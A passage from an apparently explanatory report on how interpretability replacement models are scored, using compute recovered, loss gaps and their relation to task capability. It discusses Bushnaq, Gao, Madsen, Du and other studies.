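Larger models are also harder to reconstruct with sparse autoencoders. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differed in size. With the same number of active features, the larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. So an autoencoder for a larger model has to meet a stricter target, and it needs more features even to match the error reached on a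 smaller model.

### The GPT-4 autoencoder

The best-known figure for compute recovered, 10 percent, comes from the same 2024 paper's experiment on one layer of GPT-4. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They took care to avoid dead features, which stop activating during training and waste capacity, and only 7 percent of the autoencoder's features were dead.

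They proposed this measure as more natural than the percentage against zeroed activations, on which the same reconstruction scored 98.2. The two scores are consistent. With a = 0.154, a drop to a tenth of the training compute corresponds to a gap of about 43 percent of the model's reducible loss. If that gap is also 1.8 percent of the increase in loss from zeroing, then GPT-4's reducible loss was about 4 percent of that increase. The whole difference between GPT-4 and an ideal predictor would therefore span about four points of the 0 to 100 percent scale, and nearly all of the scale measured how badly zeroing breaks the model.

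In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that interpretability researchers rarely report compute recovered, and that the GPT-4 autoencoder was the only other method they knew of with a published figure.

The conversion is also useful outside interpretability. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) studies models that can look up documents while they predict text. It uses a scaling curve to estimate how many extra training tokens a model without retrieval would need to match the loss of a model with retrieval. Retrieval became an efficient substitute for more training once a model had seen about five training tokens per parameter, after which each retrieved token replaced several training tokens. The paper cautions that this describes relative efficiency, and that the total gain may still be small if the model is already close to its limit. Similarly, a large loss of compute in a strong language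 model may correspond to only a small change in loss, measured in nats.

### A decomposition of a whole small model

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) report the most complete figures. They decomposed the parameters of a 67-million-parameter model with a loss of 2.71 nats, then measured how much compute the decomposed version recovered when run in several ways.

The runs differ in how they treat pieces that the decomposition rates as unneeded. A network rates every piece from 0 (removable) to 1 (fully needed) at each position in a text. All the runs leave out a small remainder, the difference between the original weight matrices and the sum of the pieces.

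The table shows the published losses and compute figures, with added columns for the gap and the loss recovered relative to uniform guessing. The model's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so uniform guessing has a loss of 10.83 nats.

| How the decomposed model ran | Loss (nats) | Loss gap (nats) | Loss recovered | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every piece switched on | 2.72 | 0.01 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
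| Less important pieces weakened by random amounts | 2.84 | 0.13 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

Two other variants had results between those in the last two rows. Keeping only pieces with a score above 0.1 recovered 11.3 percent of the compute, and multiplying each piece by its score recovered 9.4 percent.

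In the first row, omitting the remainder raises the loss by only about 0.01 nats, but that is equivalent to losing nearly 18 percent of the training compute. From the first row to the last, the loss recovered falls by less than 4 points, while the compute recovered falls by 74.

The lower rows test whether a few pieces are enough, and there the decomposition is in the same range as the GPT-4 autoencoder. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this a favourable comparison because they decomposed a whole model, while the autoencoder replaced one layer.

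But their model is also far weaker than GPT-4, and the same gap is equivalent to losing a smaller share of the training compute when the model is weaker. If the irreducible loss of their text were 1.82 nats, the model's reducible loss would be about 0.9 nats, and a gap of 0.13 nats would be about a seventh of that. The same gap would leave only 4 percent of the compute in the earlier example, where the reducible loss was 0.2 nats. The result is good evidence that parameter decomposition can cover every layer of a small language model with a moderate increase in loss, but it gives little reason to expect 27 percent, or even 8 percent, on a frontier model.

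### The model's own training curve

Bushnaq and colleagues looked up the point in the original model's training at which its loss on held-out text equalled the replacement's, rather than estimating that point from a fitted scaling law. They then divided the compute spent up to that point by the total. A replacement that scores 27 percent has the same loss as the original model had after 27 percent of its training compute.

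Using the training curve takes almost no extra work, because developers record it anyway. The text and the tokens also match automatically, and nobody has to estimate the irreducible loss. The drawback is that a model partway through a long training run isn't the best model that the compute used so far could have produced.

One reason is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually start with a high rate and reduce it towards the end, and much of the final improvement depends on that reduction. Bushnaq and colleagues reduced theirs gradually to a tenth of its peak over the whole run, so it was still high 27 percent of the way through. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* points out that losses recorded partway through such a run are higher than the loss of a model whose schedule was set to finish there. A shorter run with its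 own schedule would therefore have reached the replacement's loss sooner, so scoring against the unfinished run gives the replacement too high a score.

The amount of training text has the opposite effect here. The run had 100,000 steps, each with 1,024 passages of 512 tokens, or about 52 billion tokens in total. That is about 780 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often overtrain on purpose because a small model is cheap to run, and that 20 is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Late in such a run, more text hardly lowers the loss, so even a small gap in loss corresponds to a large part of the run, and the compute recovered is low.

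The re-estimated constants give a rough size for this effect. For a model of fixed size, only the term B/D^β changes during training, and after 52 billion tokens it is about 0.25 nats. Adding each of the four gaps to this term and solving for D gives the smaller amount of text that would have produced that higher loss. The compute-optimal figures instead assume a model whose loss of 2.71 nats is the lowest possible for its training compute.

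| Loss gap (nats) | Published, from the model's own curve | Calculated for a model of fixed size | Calculated for compute-optimal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82.4% | 90% | 94% |
| 0.13 | 26.9% | 32% | 47% |
| 0.23 | 11.8% | 17% | 28% |
| 0.31 | 8.0% | 11% | 19% |

The published scores are lower than both sets of calculated ones, which suggests that overtraining lowered the scores by more than the learning rate raised them. The decomposition might therefore score higher on a compute-optimal curve. The calculation is only a guide, because its constants come from different text, tokenized differently, and they predict a loss of 2.98 nats for this model when the actual loss is 2.71. For a model trained nearer to the compute-optimal ratio, overtraining would offset less of the learning-rate effect, and a score from the model's own curve would probably be too high.

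Overtraining also makes the definition of compute recovered ambiguous. With the same constants, a compute-optimal run could have reached this model's predicted loss with a little over a third of the compute. If compute recovered meant the least compute that could reach the replacement's loss, divided by the compute the developers used, even a perfect replacement would score about 36 percent. To avoid this, both losses have to be converted on the same curve. Bushnaq and colleagues give a similar warning about their comparison with GPT-4, which assumes that the two original models were about equally close to compute-optimal.

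### What a good curve costs

Fitting a proper scaling law takes many training runs. The original team trained models from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. Madsen and colleagues used fewer runs to compare four kinds of model. For each kind, they trained four to six sizes at each of four compute budgets. They also reduced the learning rate to zero separately for every checkpoint they used, because a method of estimating the final losses with less compute gave inconsistent results.

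Even so, the irreducible loss remained uncertain. The team estimated it at 1.857 nats for ordinary next-token models, with a 90 percent interval from 1.52 to 1.93. Adding their layer of concepts to the same kind of model lowered the estimate to 1.193, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.59. Both sets of models trained on the same text, and the unpredictability of text can't depend on which network predicts it, so the constant in a fitted curve is partly a product of the fit. The team thinks the concept library took up so much of the smallest models that it raised their losses and made the curve too steep.

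Extrapolation adds more error. Madsen and colleagues used their small diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens, to predict the loss of the 8-billion-parameter Steerling. They predicted 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is a good forecast by the standards of the field, but the error of 0.11 nats is larger than the gap in the earlier example between a perfect replacement and one that keeps a tenth of the compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the two-variable formula in the same way and found that its predictions got worse the further they extrapolated in compute. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of ambiguity in scaling-law estimates, describes the standard fitting procedure as still widely used.

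Compute recovered is easier to estimate than these forecasts in one respect, because a developer doesn't have to extrapolate. A replacement model nearly always does worse than the original, so the relevant part of the curve lies at smaller budgets. The developer could train one model with half of the original's compute and another with a tenth, using the same text and recipe, and see which of them the replacement beats. This wouldn't require a formula or an estimate of the irreducible loss.

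This direct test takes more compute as the claim gets stronger. Checking that a replacement keeps 10 percent of the compute takes a training run a tenth the size of the original. At 90 percent, the run is almost as large as the original, and the two losses may differ by only a few thousandths of a nat. Outside researchers mostly can't afford either run for a large model, and if the developer hasn't published its curve, they have to use constants from someone else's curve. That may be why so few papers report the figure.

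### Paying for interpretability during training

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to understand from the start, rather than explain an existing one, if they accept that it will be less capable for the same compute. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so a person can trace its inputs and outputs.

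The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing the activation of every node outside the circuit with its average. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary dense models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing a string had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the quote type to the end of the string.

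The team also checked that the circuits were necessary. Removing a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on its task, even with the rest of the network intact. They understood the nested-list circuit well enough to predict a failure. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a long enough list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability.

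Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. On the measure used for replacement models, their compute recovered would be 0.1 to 1 percent. With a = 0.154, a sparse model would have two to three times the reducible loss of a dense model trained with the same compute. If the dense model's reducible loss were 0.2 nats, the sparse model's would be 0.21 to 0.38 nats higher, but it would still recover 93 to 96 percent of the loss against the earlier baseline.

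Some of this extra compute may be avoidable. The training method leaves many neurons dead, and the team expects better optimisation and specialised software to help. But they think that networks with zeros scattered through their weights are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and they don't expect the method to produce an interpretable frontier model. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Within that range, a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had both a lower loss and smaller circuits.

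*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. This strengthens the case that the extra compute makes the models easier to interpret, although OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain unexplained.

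Madsen and colleagues report a much smaller penalty for Steerling's layer of concepts. They found that the layer shifted the scaling exponents by a small amount that did not grow with compute, and that Steerling came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling makes its final state a sum of concepts, many of them unlabelled, but leaves the layers that compute that state as dense as in an ordinary model, whereas the sparse models simplify the computation itself.

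A sparse model's circuits are direct evidence only about that model, so we can't use them to vouch for the dense models people use. OpenAI sees two ways forward: training interpretable models more efficiently, or extracting sparse circuits from dense models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction by training a sparse model to match an existing dense one, along with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They trained the sparse model so that a computation could start in one model and finish in the other, with predictions close to the dense model's. In small four-layer models, changing one interpretable channel on the sparse side and translating the change across made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single-quote character.

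With bridges, the sparse model can replace the dense one, and the loss gap measures how well it does so. Matching a frontier model on all text would still take too much compute, so the team suggests training a bridged sparse model only on a narrower set, such as text that involves deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. The loss gap on that set would then be the relevant one, and the compute recovered on general text would be little guide to whether the explanation was good enough.

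## How capability depends on loss

Compute recovered expresses a loss gap as an amount of missing training. How much the gap matters depends on what that training would have taught the model. A replacement model that falls a few percent short may still be adequate if it only guesses punctuation slightly worse. But if a strong model's reasoning depends on those last few percent, an explanation can recover 98 percent of the loss and still leave out most of the abilities that make the model worth explaining.

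### The last bits

The best-known argument that those last few percent matter is Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The essay follows a language model through training and estimates its loss at each stage in bits per character. The last column of the table converts these estimates to scores, where 0 percent is random guessing and 100 percent is a human predictor.

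| What the model has learned | Loss (bits per character) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0% |
| How common each letter is | about 5 | 41% |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3 to 4 | 55–68% |
| Which words occur together | just under 3 | about 70% |
| Sentences that start to make sense | about 2 | 82% |
| Text that sounds human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 | 82–96% |
| As much as a human predictor knows | about 0.7 | 100% |

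N-gram models, which predict from counts of short sequences in their training text, start to fall behind at a loss of around 2 bits. So on this scale, a model that can't reliably close a pair of brackets recovers roughly 80 percent of the loss.

The remaining bits of loss come from rarer and harder predictions. In one of Branwen's examples, a sentence about Janelle eating ice cream, the model must choose between "he" and "she". Guessing at random adds one bit of loss. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character, or about 0.04 nats per token if the sentence has 16 tokens. Any reader would notice a wrong pronoun, but few sentences contain such a choice. If one sentence in a hundred does, never learning pronouns raises a model's average loss by only 0.0004 nats per token. Branwen estimates that contradictions between distant sentences add even less, below a ten-thousandth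 of a bit per character.

Branwen concludes that "the last bits are deepest". The main evidence is the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, because GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. The loss fell by about a quarter between the two models, from 2.3 to 1.73 nats. The essay says it halved, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits. Correcting this strengthens the argument, because a smaller drop in loss came with the same gain in ability.

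*The Scaling Hypothesis* also gives reasons to doubt that training will reach a loss so low that the model would have to be intelligent. Training might need more text than exists, or the model might use its capacity on surface detail. A LessWrong post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, describes a scenario in which the most important abilities account for a difference in loss too small to distinguish from sampling noise. In that case, a replacement model could lack those abilities without a measurable gap in loss.

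### From loss to task score

Researchers can test the claim by plotting models' scores on a task against their loss. On hard tasks the curve is often S-shaped. Models with a high loss score at chance, which is 25 percent on questions with four options. Once the loss falls below a certain level, the score climbs quickly and then levels off near the maximum. A common formula for such a curve is:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^((L − L₀)/w))

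Here c is the chance score, L is the loss, L₀ is the loss at which the model scores halfway between chance and perfect, and w determines how gradually the score rises as loss falls. The table shows how a loss gap of 0.1 nats affects the scores of models at different points on one such curve, with illustrative values of 25 percent for c, 1.9 nats for L₀ and 0.05 for w.

| Original model's loss (nats) | Original score | Score with a 0.1-nat gap |
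|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| 1.7 | 98.7% | 91.1% |
| 1.8 | 91.1% | 62.5% |
| 2.1 | 26.3% | 25.2% |

The same gap lowers the score by about one point at either end of the curve and by 29 points on the steep part. Each task has its own curve, so a gap that hardly affects a model's performance on easier tasks can remove most of its ability on a harder one.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) measured such curves in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. On eight tasks, including trivia questions, reading comprehension and HellaSwag, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats,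 then began to rise. Two of these four are multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, which cover subjects such as law, history and engineering. The other two are GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and its Chinese translation.

Results from models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a model's loss predicted its score whatever its size. The team then trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each with a learning-rate schedule that matched the length of its run. These models largely followed the same curves, and their scores on the four harder tasks stayed close to chance.

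The four tasks that share a threshold are two kinds of task in two languages, which makes the agreement less surprising. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this way of splitting it into tokens. They suspect that the four tasks start improving late because they are harder. RACE, a reading test, has much the same format as MMLU but improved from the start. Its questions are about a passage provided to the model, while MMLU's require knowledge that the model must already have. Du and colleagues also caution that larger models won't necessarily show new thresholds.

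### Sudden jumps and scoring rules

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) counters that many of the sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right independently with probability p. The whole number is then right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the loss on each digit falls from 0.69 to 0.22 to 0.05 nats, and the average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. The share of fully correct answers rises from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. A researcher who looks only at fully correct answers will see an ability appear quite suddenly, although the model's accuracy on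 each digit improved gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped at the larger models when they counted only exact answers, but the improvement was smooth when they measured how far the same outputs were from the right answers. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance, which a small test couldn't detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of language-model tasks, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed jumps. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the correct option gets the highest probability.

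Du and colleagues responded by scoring MMLU and C-Eval with smoother measures. The probability that their models gave to the correct option still started to rise only once loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities (lower is better), improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement involved no knowledge of the subject. If the four options are correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 1.5, and a model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without using the question, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of skill. None of their models scored below 0.75 until its loss fell below the threshold.

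They have a similar objection to measuring only how probable the correct answer becomes. The wrong options can become more probable at the same time, and then the model is no better at telling the correct answer from the wrong ones.

The scoring rule explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some genuine discontinuities could exist. One possible sign of them, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), is that models trained from different random starting points can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without it.

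A small loss gap can do serious damage under either account, so the dispute matters less for interpreting the gap than it might seem. Many real tasks are all-or-nothing, such as writing a program that has to run. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a small rise in loss can eliminate most of a model's fully correct answers while leaving most of the individual steps correct. If Du and colleagues are right, it can also push the loss back above a threshold and remove the skill altogether. The accounts differ on how much of the ability a more sensitive test would still find.

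### Predicting task scores from loss

If loss determined ability in a regular way, developers could forecast a model's scores before training it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta tried to do this. The developers first fitted a line relating training compute to a model's loss on the correct answers in a benchmark. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy, using older Llama 2 models as extra data. They show the result for ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. The method uses loss on the benchmark's own answers, which should be more closely related to accuracy than loss on general text is.

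Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used loss on general text. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. They then fitted a curve to the average error on 17 tasks:

error = ε − k e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. The curve, fitted to experiments that took a twentieth of the compute, predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point. Its slope, kγe^(−γL), increases as the loss falls, so reducing the loss by a hundredth of a nat lowers the error more for a strong model than for a weak one. This agrees with a mild version of Branwen's claim, that later improvements in loss matter more but without any sudden jump.

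Two choices by Gadre and colleagues made the error easier to predict. They averaged it across tasks, which smooths out irregular ones, and they say that individual tasks can be difficult to predict. They also kept only the 17 tasks, out of 46, on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 points. This excludes tasks that only stronger models can begin to do, like the exams and maths problems on which Du and colleagues found a threshold.

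Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On each of the other 28, scores either got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

The text used to measure the loss also changed the results. The team compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve for HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed to do much better on HellaSwag, even with a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text reversed which group looked better. The relationship between a loss gap and a task score may likewise depend on the text used to measure the gap.

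The 39 percent figure may be too pessimistic for strong models. Some tasks without a trend may have been too hard for every model in the study, since the largest had only 6.9 billion parameters. A narrow range of losses can also hide a trend. Lourie and colleagues found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in one group of models with similar losses, but they found one in another group with a wider range. A loss gap usually covers a narrow range too, so even a clear curve over several nats may be a poor guide to the effect of a few hundredths of a nat.

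### Equal loss and unequal ability

If two models with the same loss were known to have the same abilities, a researcher could judge a replacement model by finding an ordinary model with the same loss and testing what it can do. The researcher wouldn't need to forecast the replacement's scores.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even when they differ in size, architecture and tokenizer. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work and calls the relationship the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss). The correspondence can hold even for tasks on which scores are hard to predict, because it only requires models with the same loss to perform equally well.

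The curves of Du and colleagues support the view that models with the same loss perform about equally well, whatever their size. The one exception is in published results for Meta's LLaMA models, where the 65-billion-parameter model did worse early in training than the smaller models did at the same loss. Du and colleagues had read these results off charts and suspected that smoothing had distorted the early points.

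Loss corresponds much less closely to capability when the models have different training data. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, by their loss on general web text. They compared this ranking with the models' scores on six hard benchmarks, including competition maths and graduate-level science. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. This shows that loss on web text is a poor way to compare the reasoning of unrelated models. It doesn't refute the correspondence between loss and capability, because the models also differed in how they were trained after pretraining.

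Patel and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues, which found that models with nearly the same loss can perform very differently on later tasks. Du and colleagues think this result has little bearing on large language models tested with prompts, because it concerns models that were trained further for each task and its theory applies only to models already close to the lowest possible loss.

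Replacement models are a harder case than any of these. A replacement comes from the same training data as the original, which is a reason to expect the correspondence between loss and capability to hold. But its loss is higher because of the substitution, not because of shorter training. It lacks whatever its interpreted parts failed to capture, which could be very different from what an undertrained model has yet to learn. Compute recovered is therefore better evidence of how well a replacement predicts text than of what it can do.

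### How the gains are spread over tokens

Two models can have the same average loss but differ in how that loss is distributed across tokens. Suppose that on a 1,000-token text, a replacement model's loss is 0.02 nats per token higher than the original's, or 20 nats in total. If the increase is the same on every token, a probability of 0.9 for the right token falls to 0.88, and the replacement would usually still prefer that token. If the whole increase falls evenly on ten tokens, each loses 2 nats. A probability of 0.9 then drops to 0.12, and the replacement would probably get all ten tokens wrong.

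Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory of why gains might be concentrated. They suppose that a language model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and either has each one or doesn't. Some quanta help with many tokens and others with very few. If k is a quantum's position in the order from most to least useful, the share of tokens that need it is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant. A model learns the most useful quanta first. If each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, a model with n quanta has:

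reducible loss ∝ n^(−α)

This gives a smooth scaling law, even though the model acquires each quantum all at once. The team showed this effect on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, a network had to work out whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. As the networks grew, the average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on each subtask fell abruptly.

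The theory implies that a model can lack many rare skills with little effect on its average loss. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 from the Pythia models. That estimate seems to describe the whole loss, while fits that subtract an irreducible loss give an exponent of about 0.35 for model size. The table uses both values and, as in the earlier examples, assumes that the original model has a reducible loss of 0.2 nats and that the baseline's loss is 5.6 nats higher than the model's.

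| Skills missing from the replacement | Loss gap if α = 0.083 | Loss gap if α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| The rarest half | 0.012 nats (99.8% recovered) | 0.055 nats (99.0% recovered) |
| The rarest nine tenths | 0.042 nats (99.2% recovered) | 0.25 nats (95.6% recovered) |

In this model, a replacement could lack half of the original's skills and still recover at least 99 percent of the loss. This result depends on the missing skills being the rarest ones. Lacking the same number of common skills would leave a far larger gap in loss. The result also counts every skill equally, although many of the rare ones may be trivial, such as knowing a particular quotation.

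Real text is more complicated than the theory. Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of several Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Near-zero losses were the most common, and larger models had them on a larger share of tokens. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024. Part of this loss is irreducible, so a large share of the average may come from tokens where there is little to learn.

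On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes, and on a few it dropped sharply at one size. The theory can explain the gradual declines if most tokens depend on many quanta. Michaud and colleagues admit that it might be simpler to assume that learning is smooth, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise.

They also looked for quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by how the model's loss on each one depended on its weights. Many groups reflected a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank at an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this is weak support for the theory. Other researchers still build on the idea. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, derives a scaling law from it.

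Patel and colleagues provide evidence that some tokens are more informative than others, without assuming that skills come in discrete pieces. They ran their 18 models over solutions written by three stronger models and calculated 80 statistics from the predictions, each weighting tokens differently. They combined the statistics into a ranking of the models and tested it on benchmarks they hadn't used to build it. The ranking's correlation with the models' actual scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. The statistic their method picked most often was how frequently a model's top prediction matched the stronger model's token, with rare tokens counting for more. Using only one statistic, chosen by the same method, gave a correlation of 0.54.

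Using better text was not enough to produce this improvement. An earlier method also uses expert solutions and weights the loss on each token by the expert's probability for it, but its correlation was only 0.33. A loss gap measured on expert solutions could therefore miss damage to reasoning if unimportant tokens get most of the weight in the average. The newsletter Interconnects similarly argues that small improvements in loss can matter, because the last few tokens a model gets wrong can decide whether it solves a hard problem.

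### One exact text and one long task

In the earlier example, a replacement model that keeps half of the original's training compute has a loss gap of 0.0225 nats per token, which adds up to 22.5 nats over a text of 1,000 tokens. The replacement therefore gives that exact text a probability about 6 billion (e^22.5) times lower than the original does.

The 6-billion-fold drop in probability greatly overstates the loss of ability. By the same calculation, an ordinary model trained with half the compute would be 6 billion times less likely to write the text, but nobody would call it 6 billion times less capable. Even the original model, with a loss of 1.893 nats per token, gives the 1,000-token text a probability of only about e^(−1893), because most of the tokens involve some free choice of wording and a vast number of other texts would do just as well. If the gap is spread evenly across the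 tokens, the replacement gives each one a probability only 2.2 percent lower than the original does.

The gap does more harm when certain tokens have to be right, such as the digits of an intermediate result or the name of a variable. If a task has m such tokens, the gap is spread evenly across tokens, and the model can't recover from a mistake, the chance of success is multiplied by e^(−0.0225m).

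| Decisive tokens | Share of the original's success rate that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 | 80% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 6 billion |

For the same average loss, fewer decisive tokens are enough to ruin the task if the gap is concentrated on them. If the gap falls entirely on the choice of wording, the success rate doesn't change.

Longer tasks are more vulnerable because they usually contain more decisive tokens. If one token in 100 is decisive, a 1,000-token answer has 10 decisive tokens, and the replacement keeps 80 percent of the original success rate. A 100,000-token task has 1,000 decisive tokens, and the replacement would almost never complete it. A benchmark of short questions could therefore show little damage from a gap that would make the replacement fail almost every long task.

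These figures assume that mistakes are independent and permanent. Schaeffer and colleagues also assume independence in their arithmetic example and acknowledge that it isn't true. Mistakes need not be permanent either, because a model working on a long task can check its work. If the replacement caught and repaired nine out of ten of its additional mistakes, it would keep about 11 percent of the original's success rate over 1,000 decisive tokens. But it may also have lost some of the original's ability to find mistakes.

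## Measuring the gap on hard tasks and post-trained models

Most published loss gaps were measured on web text or similar text written by people. That suits a model that has only been through pretraining, the long first stage of training in which it learns to predict such text. Today's frontier models also go through post-training, which gives them a good deal of their ability in mathematics and programming. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the successful responses more likely. Many of these models also work as agents on long tasks, where much of the text they read is their own earlier output.

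Reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to predict web text, and a post-trained model may predict it worse than it did before post-training. A replacement model that undid some of the post-training could therefore shrink the loss gap on web text, or even make it negative by predicting the text better than the original, despite having lost some of the abilities that matter most.

Compute recovered has the same weakness. The scaling curve relates pretraining compute to loss on pretraining text, so it doesn't include compute spent on reinforcement learning. A replacement that scores 90 percent might have kept everything the model gained from reinforcement learning, or none of it.

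### Alternatives to web-text loss

Researchers can keep the substitution test but change what they measure. The smallest change is to calculate the loss gap on a chosen domain, such as worked solutions to maths problems. This requires only a suitable collection of texts, but people or other models wrote those texts, so they may not resemble what the model itself would write.

Another option is to let the original model write responses and then compare the two models' predictions at every token:

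divergence on own text = average of KL(original's probabilities ‖ replacement's probabilities)

On text sampled from the original model, the loss gap equals the KL divergence on average, because the original's probabilities are the true ones for that text. The gap therefore can't be negative, apart from sampling noise.

The most direct measure is the task score with the replacement running. The replacement writes its own answers, and the researcher grades them as for any other model. Only this test shows how the replacement's mistakes affect what it writes next. When the replacement runs on text written by the original model, its mistakes never enter the context, because the original chose every earlier token.

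A standard result in information theory, Pinsker's inequality, connects the last two measures. Let K be the total divergence over a whole response, which is the average per token multiplied by the average length. For any task scored from 0 to 1:

difference in score ≤ √(K/2)

The replacement is guaranteed to score within 10 percentage points of the original only if K is at most 0.02 nats. That allows an average divergence of 0.00002 nats per token for responses of 1,000 tokens, and about 0.0000015 for responses of 13,000 tokens. An average of 0.0225 nats per token, the gap that was equivalent to halving the training compute in the earlier example, guarantees nothing about the score at either length.

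This worst-case bound assumes that the differences fall where they do the most harm. Real replacements can do far better than the bound guarantees, so researchers have to run the task to measure how well a replacement performs.

### Tasks that separate strong models from weak ones

The 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discusses one way to use task scores. A weaker model gets most of the way to a stronger one's loss on web text, but the two are much further apart on some tasks. The dialogue's example is the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with illustrative scores of 50 percent for GPT-4 and 20 percent for GPT-3.5.

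Suppose GPT-4 solves 50 percent of a set of problems, GPT-3.5 solves 20 percent, and an explanation of GPT-4, run in place of the model, solves 40 percent. The explanation must solve some problems that GPT-3.5 doesn't, amounting to at least 20 percent of the set. It therefore contains something that GPT-3.5 lacks, even though it keeps only 80 percent of GPT-4's score and two thirds of the difference between the two models' scores.

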